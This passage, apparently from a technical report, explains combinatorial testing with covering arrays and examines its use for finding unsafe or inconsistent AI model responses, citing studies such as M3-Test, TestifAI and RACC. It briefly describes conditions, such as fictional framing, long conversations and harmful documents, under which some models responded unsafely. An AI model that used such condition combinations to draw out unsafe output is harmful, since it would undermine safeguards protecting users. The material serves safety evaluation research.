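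If the four self-harm cells produced 2, 4, 4 and 54 unsafe responses, the interaction would be 24 points, as in the invented example. If the responses are independent, its standard error would be 3.5 points. With five suspects, the Bonferroni correction requires a 99 percent interval, which would run from 15 to 33 points. A false alarm with a true rate of 2 percent would produce about 4 failures in 200, so the tester would drop it from the list. Before reporting the interaction, the tester would also have people label a sample from each cell, in case the judge's errors differ between cells. To find out whether the problem is specific to self-harm, the tester would run the same four cells in another category, which would take 800 more responses.

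The screen is weakest at detecting moderate failure rates. It would miss a cell with a 5 percent unsafe rate about four times out of five. Doubling the first stage to 60 responses per cell and flagging any cell with two or more failures would catch 81 percent of such cells. But if the other cells had a rate of 1 percent, it would also flag about 24 of them, and following up those false alarms would take another 19,000 responses.

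## Covering arrays and combination coverage in software testing

For decades, software testers have looked for failures that depend on combinations of conditions, and they have a method for finding them with few tests. In one example from US recall records, a medical device could fail when its altitude adjustment was 0 meters and its total flow was below 2.2 liters per minute. Kuhn's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* uses this example to show how the fault can go unnoticed in a program. The code checks the flow only if the altitude setting is 0, and it runs the faulty instructions only if the flow is also below 2.2. A tester who tried 0 meters with 5 liters per minute, and then 1,000 meters with 1 liter per minute, would see the device work both times.

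If the device always fails when both conditions hold and never otherwise, its failure rates in the four cells are 0, 0, 0 and 100 percent, an interaction of 100 percentage points. A single test in the last cell is enough to find the fault. But a device has many settings, and nobody knows in advance which two matter. A covering array solves this by including every combination of values for every pair of settings.

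### A covering array in full

A covering array is a list of tests in which every combination of levels of any t factors appears at least once. The number t is the array's strength. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, use the standard notation CA(N; t, k, v) for an array with N tests, strength t and k factors of v levels each. One of their arrays is a CA(5; 2, 4, 2), which covers all pairs for four two-level factors. Applied to the invented safety example, with answer format as a fourth factor, it looks like this:

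| Test | Harm category | Framing | Context | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Self-harm | Fiction | After twenty turns | List |
| 2 | Fraud | Plain question | First message | List |
| 3 | Fraud | Plain question | After twenty turns | Free text |
| 4 | Fraud | Fiction | First message | Free text |
| 5 | Self-harm | Plain question | First message | Free text |

To check the array, write 0 for fraud, plain question, first message and free text, and 1 for the other levels. Each pair of factors must then show all four combinations. The numbers below are the tests in which each one occurs:

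| Pair of factors | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category, framing | 2, 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Category, context | 2, 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Category, format | 3, 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Framing, context | 2, 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Framing, format | 3, 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Context, format | 4, 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

No entry is empty, so five of the 16 cells cover all 24 pairs of levels. Four tests would not be enough, because four can cover all pairs for at most three two-level factors.

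### Why covering arrays are poor at measuring effects

Orthogonal arrays are stricter and require every combination of levels of any t factors to appear equally often. Halves A and B of the fractional factorial design described earlier are orthogonal arrays, since each pair of levels appears once in each half. The five-test array is not orthogonal, because every "0 and 0" pair appears twice and every other pair appears once.

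A covering array can need fewer tests than an orthogonal array because each combination has to appear only at least once, not equally often. To cover every pair of values for four two-level factors, a covering array needs five tests and an orthogonal array needs eight. SBA Research (2019) points out in a tutorial on the method that a covering array always exists, while some sets of factors have no suitable orthogonal array.

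The drawback is that simple comparisons become misleading. Suppose a model's unsafe rate is 60 percent for self-harm and zero for fraud, and the other factors have no effect. In the five-test array, fiction appears in tests 1 and 4, whose rates of 60 and 0 percent average 30 percent. Plain questions appear in tests 2, 3 and 5, which average 20 percent. Fiction therefore seems to add 10 points, but only because self-harm makes up half of the fiction tests and a third of the others. A regression could correct for this, but it would need all five results to estimate the overall level and four main effects, so it could not also estimate interactions.

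A covering array is better suited to finding failures, but a failed test doesn't reveal its cause. If only test 1 fails, the cause could be any of its six pairs of levels, or a combination of three or four levels. The tester can narrow this down with four more tests, each changing one factor of the failed test. If the failure disappears when the category or the framing changes, but persists when the context or the format changes, the likely cause is the combination of self-harm and fiction. One-factor-at-a-time testing works well here because it starts from a known failure instead of a safe baseline. It is less reliable when several combinations cause failures, since removing one may leave another in place.

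### How the number of tests grows

The minimum number of tests in a covering array of strength t is at least the product of the numbers of levels in the t factors with the most levels. For example, if two factors have 10 and 5 levels, they form 50 pairs, and each test can cover only one of those pairs, so covering them all takes at least 50 tests.

Additional factors often require few extra tests, because each test covers many pairs. Twenty two-level factors have 1,048,576 possible combinations, but a single test covers 190 pairs of levels. According to a formula that Serra and colleagues cite, N tests can cover all pairs for up to C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉) two-level factors. C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n, and ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N, rounded up. Seven tests are enough for up to 15 factors and eight for up to 35, so 20 factors need eight.

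The saving is much smaller with few factors that have many levels:

| Factors | Cells | Tests for all pairs | Tests for all triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 with 2 levels each | 17 billion | 8 | 33 |
| 11 with 2 to 9 levels | 155,520 | 81 | 405 |
| 10 with 2 levels each | 1,024 | 6 | 13 |
| 4 with 5, 5, 4 and 2 levels | 200 | 25 | 100 |
| 3 with 10, 5 and 4 levels | 200 | 50 | 200 |

The 33 and 13 come from arrays in *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a NIST guide. The row with 11 factors describes the options of a Windows file-comparison program that *On Use of Coverage Metrics in Assessing Effectiveness of Combinatorial Test Designs* (Czerwonka, 2013) used as a test case. The program's two largest factors have nine levels each and the next largest has five, so the test sets of 81 and 405 match the minimums of 9 × 9 and 9 × 9 × 5.

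The last row is the earlier example of ten harm categories, five framings and four contexts. Covering all pairs takes 50 of its 200 cells, and covering all triples takes all 200 because there are only three factors. Splitting the harm categories into 20 would double the minimum for pairs to 100. Adding factors with few levels doesn't always require more tests. The 2,400-cell version, which adds answer formats, system prompts and languages, still needs only 50 tests to cover every pair.

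Covering arrays of higher strength t require many more tests. For k factors with v levels each, the number of tests grows roughly in proportion to vᵗ log k, so raising t by one multiplies it by about v. With 20 factors of ten levels each, one tool covered all pairs in 180 tests. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) estimates that covering every four-way combination of levels would take about 20,000. That is a lot to run by hand, but a tiny fraction of the 10²⁰ possible combinations of all 20 factors.

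### Building an array one factor at a time

Finding the smallest array is usually difficult, so testers use programs that produce a reasonably small one. A widely used method is IPOG (In-Parameter-Order-General), which Lei, Kacker and colleagues introduced in 2007. It starts with tests that cover every combination of values for the first t factors, then adds the remaining factors one by one.

Bryce, Lei and colleagues (2010), in *Combinatorial Testing*, work through a pairwise example with two factors of two levels and one of three. With safety factors in place of theirs, IPOG starts with all four combinations of framing and context. It then adds a harm category to each existing test, choosing the level that covers the most new pairs:

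1. Plain question, first message: fraud. Any category would cover two new pairs, so the choice is arbitrary.
2. Plain question, after twenty turns: self-harm.
3. Fiction, first message: illegal drugs.
4. Fiction, after twenty turns: fraud. This covers two new pairs. Self-harm would cover only one, because test 2 already combines it with twenty turns, and drugs would cover only one because test 3 already combines them with fiction.

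This step is called horizontal growth because it makes each row of the table longer. It leaves four pairs uncovered: plain questions about drugs, fiction about self-harm, self-harm in a first message, and drugs after twenty turns.

Vertical growth adds new rows for the missing pairs. A fifth test combines a plain question with drugs and leaves the context open. Setting the context to "after twenty turns" covers another missing pair. A sixth test combines fiction with self-harm, and setting its context to "first message" covers the last pair. The result is six tests, the minimum for factors with three and two levels.

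IPOG doesn't always produce the fewest possible tests, because it makes the best choice at each step without looking ahead. In Lei and colleagues' example, which covers all triples for three two-level factors and one three-level factor, it produces 14 tests when 12 would be enough. Other programs search for smaller arrays by repeatedly altering an existing one, but they usually take longer.

### Combinations that cannot occur

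Some combinations are impossible. For instance, a first message can't follow an earlier refusal, so an evaluation that varies both conversation length and earlier refusals has to exclude that pair. Deleting the impossible tests from a finished array is a poor solution, because a deleted test may have been the only one that covered a valid pair.

Test generators account for forbidden combinations while they build the array. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three operating systems, three browsers, two types of network and two databases, which make 36 possible configurations. A rule against combining Linux, Internet Explorer and a local network excludes two of them, one for each database, and leaves 34. Nine tests still cover every pair of values, because Linux can appear with a local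 network in a test that uses another browser.

Constraints can also imply others that nobody wrote down. If fiction requires free text, and free text requires a certain system prompt, then fiction can't occur with any other system prompt. A generator that overlooked this would search for a test that doesn't exist. Serra and colleagues note that finding the smallest pairwise array for two-level factors is easy without constraints but becomes NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden. This means no known algorithm solves every large case quickly.

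### Measuring the coverage of existing tests

Testers can also apply the same idea to tests they already have. The t-way coverage of a set of tests is the share of all combinations of levels of t factors that it includes. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, calculate it for four tests of four two-level factors, a, b, c and d. The tests are 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111:

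| Factors | Pairs included | Pairs missing | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 00, 01, 10 | 11 | 75% |
| a, c | 00, 01, 10 | 11 | 75% |
| a, d | 00, 01, 11 | 10 | 75% |
| b, c | 00, 11 | 01, 10 | 50% |
| b, d | 00, 01, 10, 11 | none | 100% |
| c, d | 00, 01, 10, 11 | none | 100% |

The tests include 19 of the 24 pairs, so their two-way coverage is 79 percent. Their three-way coverage is 47 percent, or 15 of 32 combinations. Testers can also use the list of missing pairs to choose what to test next. Adding tests 1100 and 1010 would bring two-way coverage to 100 percent.

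Combination coverage shows how much one-factor-at-a-time testing misses. In the 200-cell safety example, the 17 tests around a baseline include every level of every factor, so one-way coverage is 100 percent. But they include only 35 of the 110 pairs (32 percent) and 17 of the 200 triples (8.5 percent).

A test set with full coverage at one strength can have much lower coverage at the next. Half B of the earlier fractional design, which misses the only failing cell, has 100 percent two-way coverage but only 50 percent three-way coverage.

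Coverage is still a useful guide to how many faults a set of tests will find. Qin and colleagues compared several measures on 295,624 sets of tests for open-source programs and found that coverage of level combinations was a valid predictor of fault detection. The prediction is imprecise because two arrays of equal strength can contain different tests. Czerwonka generated 100 test sets at each strength from one to five for four Windows programs and measured how much of each program's code they ran. Higher-strength sets usually ran more code and differed less in how much they ran. But for a text-search program, 24 of the 100 three-way sets ran less code than the worst of the two-way sets.

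### How many conditions a fault needs

Pairwise testing would be enough if no fault needed more than two conditions. To find out how many conditions real faults need, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo analyzed 329 error reports from a NASA system for storing scientific data. They compared the results with earlier studies of medical devices, the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server. Bryce and colleagues list these figures together with later ones for network security software. The table gives the share of faults, in percent, that need no more than the given number of conditions:

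| Software | 1 condition | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Up to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |

Single conditions caused most of the faults in medical devices but only about a sixth of those in network security. Testing every pair of conditions would have missed 3 percent of the medical device faults and 38 percent of the network security faults. No fault needed more than six conditions to trigger it, and NIST's *Combinatorial testing*, updated in June 2025, reports that nobody has since found a fault that needs more than six.

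Researchers at NIST use the term "interaction rule" for this pattern, in which one or two conditions cause most failures and progressively fewer failures need three or more. If no fault in a program needs more than t conditions, a covering array of strength t is in principle as good as testing every cell. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes arrays of strength four to six as "effectively exhaustive" on this basis, but adds that they can't guarantee finding every defect.

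The rule is based on faults that someone was able to explain. Only 109 of the 342 recalls in the medical-device study contained enough information to count the conditions. Faults with many conditions may be missing because they are harder to diagnose. *The Relationship between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved in Failures* found that hard-to-reproduce bugs tend to involve more interacting factors, which supports this concern. But some faults listed with six conditions may need fewer, because the researchers counted a condition whenever a browser or server report didn't make clear whether it was necessary.

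The small number of variables in most program decisions may explain part of the pattern. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* reports a count of 7,685 decision points in the software of two aircraft models. About 74 percent depended on one variable, 94 percent on one or two, and 98 percent on three or fewer, although one decision point depended on 19. If a faulty branch checks two variables, only those two must have particular values to trigger the fault, as in the medical device.

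Most of the programs in the table had a smaller share of simple faults than this count would predict. The guide suggests that testing and everyday use remove the simple faults first, leaving those that need more conditions. Kuhn notes that the NASA database had tens of users and the network software hundreds of millions, which fits the idea that wider use removes more of the simple faults. But the programs also differed in size and purpose, and the medical devices, which were already on the market, had the largest share of faults that needed at most two conditions. The data are therefore consistent with the explanation but don't establish it.

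### The case against pairwise testing

The software testing specialists James Bach and Patrick Schroeder argued that pairwise testing often works less well than promised. *Pairwise Data-Driven Automation* (2008), a tester's blog post, summarizes their view that the method's success depends on seven things, including which factors and levels the tester chooses, how the factors actually depend on each other, whether the tester can recognize a problem, how often each combination occurs in use, and how severe its failures are.

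The choice of levels matters even in the medical-device example. A tester can't try every flow and has to pick a few, perhaps 3, 6 and 10 liters per minute. A covering array of any strength would then miss the fault, which occurs only below 2.2 liters per minute, but the coverage report would still show 100 percent. The same would happen if the tester left out altitude. Testers usually group values they expect the program to treat alike and test at least one from each group, but they can only guess where the boundaries between groups lie.

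Recognizing a failure can be equally hard. A program that crashes has obviously failed, but an online store that charges the wrong price may appear to work. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* warns that 1,000 generated tests are of little use if nobody knows what the program should output for each. Testers can build checks into the program that flag inconsistencies between related values. In tests of smart cards, this approach found 80 to 90 percent of errors. Testers can also calculate the expected results with a separate mathematical model of the program, but this takes more work.

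Michael Bolton had written in favor of pairwise testing, but he withdrew much of that support in DevelopSense's *Pairwise Testing* (2007), citing Bach and Schroeder. On one badly delayed project, he had spent a long time preparing a pairwise table before using the product. A manager liked the table because it would impress the auditors. When Bolton finally tried the product, he found so many serious problems that the pairwise tests were a waste of time.

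A reader replied that the method can still be a good starting point because it gives testers a simple way to explore a suspected interaction, makes them think about which factors are worth combining, and sets an agreed stopping point when the budget is limited. If the first tests find failures, the tester can design more specific tests. The reader also warned that testers often enter a combination of values without continuing far enough to see how the program uses those values.

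Bach and Schroeder also suggested that random tests might do just as well. Random testing is inefficient if the goal is to include every combination. For ten factors with four levels each, *Practical Combinatorial Testing* gives a covering array of 151 tests that includes all triples, while random selection needs more than 900. But 151 random tests would include about 91 percent of the triples on average (1 − (63/64)¹⁵¹), since any given triple has a 1 in 64 chance of appearing in each test, and the additional random tests are needed only to include the rest. A covering array therefore has a large advantage when missing a single combination could be serious, but a small one when the tester only wants to find some of the faults.

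Using covering arrays of higher strength, which require more tests, addresses the objection that pairs are not enough, but it doesn't account for how often each combination occurs or how much harm it causes. A covering array can include a rare, harmless combination as often as a common, dangerous one. NIST's free test generator, ACTS, partly solves this by allowing different strengths for different factors. A tester can cover all combinations of the few factors most likely to cause serious harm together, and only pairs of the rest.

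## Whether combination coverage works for AI models

A covering array includes every combination of levels of any t factors. In ordinary software, that guarantees finding a fault if several assumptions hold:

- A limited set of factors and levels describes every condition that matters.
- Each level means the same thing in every test.
- The same test always gives the same result.
- The tester can reliably tell a pass from a failure.
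- No failure needs more than t conditions.

Language models break the assumption of repeatable results outright, and they meet the others only in part.

### Repeating each test

A faulty medical device that fails whenever two settings coincide needs only one test with those settings. A language model might fail in only some of its responses to the same combination. If a combination has a 27 percent unsafe rate, a tester who collects a single response will see nothing wrong 73 percent of the time. The table shows how many independent responses would give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, and the total for the 50-test array that covers all pairs in the 200-cell example:

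| True unsafe rate | Chance of missing it with one response | Responses needed per test | Total for 50 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 50 |
| 80% | 20% | 2 | 100 |
| 27% | 73% | 10 | 500 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 | 2,950 |
| 1% | 99% | 299 | 14,950 |

Testing all 200 cells would take four times as many responses as the array in every row, so the array still reduces the work when tests are repeated. But because of that repetition, the number of tests in an array is a poor guide to how many responses it requires from a language model.

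In 2025, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues reported in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* that GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes gave different answers to an identical question. A covering array's index is the number of times each combination has to appear, and designers set it to 1 for ordinary software. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest that language models may need a higher index, but do not say how high.

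A tester can raise the index by repeating the same tests or by testing each pair with different levels of the other factors. The second method also covers more three-way combinations. In the 200-cell example, testing every pair of category and framing once in each of four contexts would produce the full factorial design.

### Levels that stand for many prompts

Unlike an altitude setting of 0 meters, which is a single value, "fictional framing" could mean a bedtime story, a screenplay or a role-playing game, and a model may handle each differently. The label "self-harm, fiction, after twenty turns" therefore fits a huge number of conversations, so a tester needs many different prompts for each row of the array. Even then, full coverage means only that the tests include every combination of labels.

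One way to make levels precise is to treat each word as a factor and its synonyms as levels. In 2023, Garn, Kampel and Leithner did this with yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ benchmark. They generated reworded questions that covered every pair of synonyms from different words and gave them to two early language models, T5 and LLaMa. Accuracy stayed roughly the same as on the original questions, according to the summary in *Using Combinatorial Testing for Prompt Engineering of LLMs in Medicine* (Perko, Nica and Wotawa, 2024).

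These levels are clear, but each array covers only the rewordings of one sentence. Garn and colleagues also had to assume that replacing words with synonyms left the meaning, and so the correct answer, unchanged. They later developed the method into a free tool, SBA Research's *KomMKonLLM*, which can test more than 150 models at a chosen interaction strength. In their project summary, *Zusammenfassung*, Leithner, Kampel and Garn (2025) list better generation of rewordings among the planned improvements.

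### Telling a pass from a failure

A covering array supplies test inputs but not the correct outputs. Perko and colleagues needed both when they tested how the wording of a request affected medical diagnoses by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They varied how the prompt introduced the symptoms, what kind of diagnosis it asked for, whether it mentioned age and gender, and how long or detailed the answer should be. There are 192 possible combinations of these factors, but 24 prompts covered every pair of options from different factors.

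Perko and colleagues scored GPT-4o against an online symptom checker maintained by medical professionals. For a woman with a firm breast lump and fluid discharge, the checker gave three possible diagnoses: breast cancer, a cyst, and mastopathy (a benign breast condition). GPT-4o received one point for each of these it named. Only one of the 24 prompts, which included a request for the ten most likely diagnoses, produced all three.

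The scoring favored the prompt that asked for ten diagnoses. A prompt that asks for one diagnosis can score at most one out of three, however good the answer, while a list of ten has many chances to match. If a tester counted every score below three as a failure, every single-diagnosis prompt would fail because of the scoring rule. The array would cover the combinations correctly but produce misleading results.

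Testers don't need correct answers if they check only whether a model is consistent. Chandrasekaran and colleagues did this by reordering the options in multiple-choice questions. Four options have 24 possible orders, but the researchers used a sequence covering array, a list of orders in which any three options appear in every possible sequence. Six orders are enough to cover all 24 three-option sequences, with each order containing four of them.

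GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its answer in at least one of the six orders for 21 percent of marketing questions and 98 percent of algebra questions. In four subjects, the researchers also tested all 23 alternative orders. Testing just the six orders found between 78 and 100 percent of the inconsistent questions that testing all 23 found.

Those figures may include changes unrelated to order, since the model didn't always answer identical questions the same way. If each answer had a 5 percent chance of changing at random, answers to 26 percent of questions would change at least once in six tests, and answers to 69 percent would in 23 tests. Repeating the original order several times would show how many changes to expect by chance.

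### M3-Test

To learn how many failures a covering array misses, a tester has to run the combinations it leaves out. Wan and Wang did this in November 2026 with M3-Test, a study of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They took 1,500 questions about photographs and made 20 changes to each photograph and 20 to the wording of each question. Each set of 20 consisted of five types of change at four strengths. The photograph changes were blur, noise, compression, brightness and contrast. The wording changes were typing errors, neighboring-key errors, misread characters such as "0" for "o", altered spacing and punctuation, and altered capitals.

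Each question therefore had one original version, 40 versions with a single change, and 400 with a change to both the photograph and the wording. Four models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters answered all 441 versions of every question, giving 2.6 million answers. Another language model judged most answers that did not exactly match a reference answer.

The main results concern the questions that a model answered correctly in the original version and under all 40 single changes:

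| Model | Questions that passed every single-change test | Share of their joint tests that failed | Share of them that failed at least one joint test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 1.05% | 61.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 550 | 0.30% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 0.51% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 0.42% | 25.8% |

For one question, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "black" when either the photograph was slightly blurred or the wording contained misread characters, but answered "brown" when both changes occurred together. The model passed every test of this question that combined two changes at full strength. It failed only four of the question's 400 joint tests, all with blur and misread characters.

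The failures clustered in certain questions. Qwen2.5-VL's 1,111 joint failures came from 155 of the 540 questions, an average of about seven for each of those 155. If the failures had fallen at random, about 87 percent of the questions would have had at least one.

Average accuracy does not reveal these failures. Across all 1,500 questions, Qwen3-VL's accuracy was 75.60 percent with no changes, 74.28 percent with one change and 72.96 percent with two. The second change lowered accuracy by 1.32 points, as much as the first, so the average interaction in percentage points was zero. Calculated the same way, it was less than 0.1 points in each of the other three models. Questions that failed only when both changes were applied raised the joint failure rate, but two other groups of questions offset them. Some failed under each change alone, so they counted once instead of twice when the changes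 were combined. Others failed under one change but passed when the second was added.

### What a passing set of tests leaves undiscovered

Because Wan and Wang had results for every combination, they could pick any smaller set of joint tests and calculate what it would have missed. They call a question affected if it passes all the single-change tests but fails at least one of the 400 joint tests. Two measures describe the smaller set:

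discovery = affected questions that the set catches / all affected questions

residual failure = affected questions that the set misses / all questions that pass the set

Suppose a tester runs only the 25 joint tests that pair a full-strength photograph change with a full-strength wording change. For Qwen2.5-VL, these catch 92 of the 155 affected questions, so discovery is 59 percent. The other 63 are among the 448 of 540 questions that pass, so residual failure is 63/448, or 14 percent. For Qwen3-VL, discovery is 63 percent and residual failure is 11 percent. Running the 100 tests that pair changes of equal strength, at all four levels, raises discovery to 78 percent for both models and reduces residual failure to 8 percent for Qwen2.5-VL and 7 percent for Qwen3-VL.

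Full-strength tests miss so many questions partly because the program that made the changes chose them separately at each strength. The strongest typing errors could fall on different words from the milder ones, and one brightness level could lighten a photograph that another darkened. Pairing full-strength photograph changes with wording changes one level weaker exposed more than half of the Qwen2.5-VL questions that the full-strength pairs had missed.

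Of the 661,500 inputs planned for each model, only 384,069 were distinct, because at some levels the program's random edits did not always change a short question. A coverage count based on labels would have included all the duplicates.

Wan and Wang also checked whether the failures were real. They reran every joint failure of the two Qwen models, and about 90 percent failed again. When they reran an equal number of joint tests that had passed, 0.3 percent failed for one model and 0.6 percent for the other. Results were not fully repeatable even though the models always chose the most probable next word. They also reviewed 71 failures that were each the only joint failure for their question, and confirmed 57.

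### Why covering arrays found fewer failures

Wan and Wang then compared ways of choosing 25 joint tests per question. For the covering arrays, they treated the kind of photograph change, its strength, the kind of wording change and its strength as four factors. Covering every pair of levels takes at least 25 tests, because there are five kinds of each change. These are the percentages of affected questions that each method found, without counting duplicate inputs:

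| Model | Random tests | Pairwise covering arrays | Strongest changes first | Order learned from other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 46 | 51 | 61 | 66 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 40 | 55 | 68 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 43 | 53 | 65 | 80 |
| Qwen3-VL | 44 | 57 | 68 | 80 |

The figures for covering arrays are averages over 64 different arrays. For every model, testing the strongest changes first found more affected questions than the best of those arrays did.

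Both methods combine each kind of photograph change with each kind of wording change once, but they use different strengths. A covering array must include every pair of strengths, so many of its tests use mild changes that rarely cause failures. It would work well if a failure depended on only two of the four factors, such as blur with misread characters at any strength. But most failures here also required particular strengths, and an array tests only one of the 16 strength combinations for each pair of changes.

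What counts as full pairwise coverage of a library also depends on how the tester chooses the factors. If the tester instead treats the 20 photograph changes as levels of one factor and the 20 wording changes as levels of another, covering all pairs takes all 400 joint tests rather than 25.

The most successful order ranked the joint tests by how often they had caused failures in the other three models on different photographs. Testing in this order found about 15 percentage points more of the affected questions than the strongest-first order for Qwen2.5-VL and 13 points more for Qwen3-VL. The 5-point gain for BLIP-2 could be due to chance. Failures in one Qwen model may have helped predict failures in the other, since both come from the same developer, but LLaVA-1.5 gained 11 points with no closely related model in the study.

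This advantage depends on having earlier results. Collecting them from scratch would take more than 300,000 model calls, while testing 300 new questions with the learned order takes 10,000 to 13,000. A developer that tests every new release of a model would already have these results. The developer would still have to test the new release, because it can fail questions that its predecessor answered correctly. Of the 385 questions that Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly in all 441 versions, Qwen3-VL got 78 wrong in at least one version.

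M3-Test measures whether answers are correct, not whether they are safe. Its changes imitate poor photographs and careless typing, its questions don't follow an earlier conversation, and its models are small. Safety factors such as harm category have no obvious order of strength, so a safety tester can't simply start with the strongest levels. Ranking combinations by past failures would be easier to adapt, but the study has no evidence that unsafe responses transfer between models in the same way.

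### Predicting larger combinations from smaller ones

Another way to run fewer tests is to predict the results of large combinations from the results of smaller ones. In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) tested whether results with one or two changes could predict results with three or four. They used five classification models. Four classified images, including handwritten digits and traffic signs, and the fifth judged whether two written questions meant the same thing.

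Three kinds of change, each absent or at one of five strengths, give 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. One has no changes, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have three. TestifAI runs the 91 combinations with at most two changes and uses the results to train a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The forest then estimates accuracy for the other 125.

The simplest prediction assumes that the changes act independently. If a model keeps 90, 80 and 70 percent accuracy under three separate changes, it would then keep 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 percent, under all three together. Testers can check this assumption by comparing the measured result for each pair with the product of its two single results. The random forest doesn't need the assumption, because it can learn from pairs that violate it.

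Arif and colleagues report an overall error of less than 7 percent in estimating average accuracy. More than 90 percent of the estimates for the 216 individual combinations were within 10 percentage points of the true accuracy. The forest was trained on results for 91 of those combinations, so the share could be as low as 83 percent for the other 125. The largest error for any group of combinations was 10.9 points, for the group in which all three changes were at strength three or above.

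Skipping the tests that combined three changes reduced the number of model runs by 58 percent. Also stopping each test once its result had settled increased the reduction to between 62 and 83 percent for the image models, but made no further difference for the language model. With four kinds of change there are 1,296 combinations, of which only 171 have two changes or fewer. Training on those 171 gave an average error similar to the one with three kinds of change.

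These results suggest that interactions among three or four changes were mostly small or predictable in this setting. If they had been large and irregular, a program trained only on single changes and pairs could not have predicted accuracy this well. But the program predicted average accuracy over a set of inputs. M3-Test shows that averages can follow a simple pattern while many individual questions fail only under particular combinations.

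An error of several points also matters more for safety, where a developer may need to distinguish an unsafe rate of 1 percent from one of 8 percent. The method would fail on a model that was unsafe only when three conditions occurred together, because the model would pass all 91 training tests and the forest would predict that it was safe everywhere. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that TestifAI can be wrong when larger combinations have effects that pairs don't reveal. They recommend running a modest number of three-change tests if a tester suspects such effects.

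### Coverage of training data

Researchers at NIST and Virginia Tech apply combination coverage to data as well as to tests. A machine learning model learns its behavior from examples, so a combination missing from those examples may cause problems later. A self-driving car, for instance, might train on foggy days and clear nights but never on foggy nights.

*Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) proposed measuring the difference between two data sets by the combinations they cover, and used this measure to help predict how well a model trained on one data set would perform on another. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) used coverage to select demanding test sets of handwritten digits. NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems CT4AIES*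 project now offers training in these methods and in a tool for exploring data coverage.

Coverage usually records only whether a combination appears, but a model that learns statistically may need many examples of it. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, measured how often combinations appeared in training data and made some more common than others. This sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it. Standard measures of feature importance did not predict the effect, and adding more data did not always remove it. These results show that a list of missing combinations is not enough to predict where a model will perform badly. However, this pilot study used one data set and several older machine learning methods, so it doesn't show how many examples of a combination a language model needs.

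### Coverage measured inside the model

Testers can also measure coverage by a model's internal activity, so they don't have to name factors in advance. Earlier methods counted how many of a network's neurons a set of tests activated. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this count is a poor guide to safety because most of that activity has nothing to do with harm.

RACC records the model's internal activity on 100 harmful prompts and finds the 64 directions in which that activity varies most. Wei and colleagues treat these directions as safety concepts. RACC then measures how strongly each test prompt activates each concept. One of its six scores is similar to two-way coverage. It is the share of the 2,016 concept pairs for which at least one test prompt activates both concepts.

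Wei and colleagues judged the scores by adding different kinds of prompts to a test set and measuring how the scores changed. Harmless prompts should barely raise a score, while prompts that had made the model respond unsafely should raise it more than ordinary harmful ones. They tested three models with about 7 billion parameters each: Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5. On one benchmark, adding harmless prompts raised the average RACC score by 0.8 percent and the average neuron-based score by 21.6 percent. On another, adding prompts that had caused unsafe responses raised the average RACC score by 17.9 percent and the average neuron-based score by 12.9 percent.

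The pairwise score was less informative. For Qwen 2.5, the basic test set on the first benchmark already activated practically every pair, so more prompts could not raise the score. For Vicuna on that benchmark, adding ordinary harmful prompts raised the score by 12.7 percent, while adding prompts that had caused unsafe responses raised it by only 10.4 percent. Wei and colleagues wanted the second increase to be larger.

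RACC can help a tester discard repetitive or irrelevant prompts, but it requires access to a model's internal activity. Its directions come from statistics and have no names, so a tester can't turn a missing pair into an instruction such as "test fiction in long conversations". The starting prompts determine which concepts the program can find, much as the choice of factors limits an ordinary covering array. The experiments also don't show how many unsafe combinations remain in a model after a test set reaches a high score.

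### How many conditions safety failures need

Testers can justify using small covering arrays on ordinary software because studies of real faults found none that needed more than six conditions to trigger it. No published study appears to have made a similar count for safety failures in language models, so testers can't assume that covering pairs of conditions, or even combinations of six, is enough.

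In the experiments on harmful examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures on finance needed two conditions, harmful documents and a request to continue in their style. Grok 4.1's failures seem to have needed a third, that the harmful text came from its own earlier replies. But the researchers chose these conditions in advance, so the results don't show how many conditions a typical failure needs.

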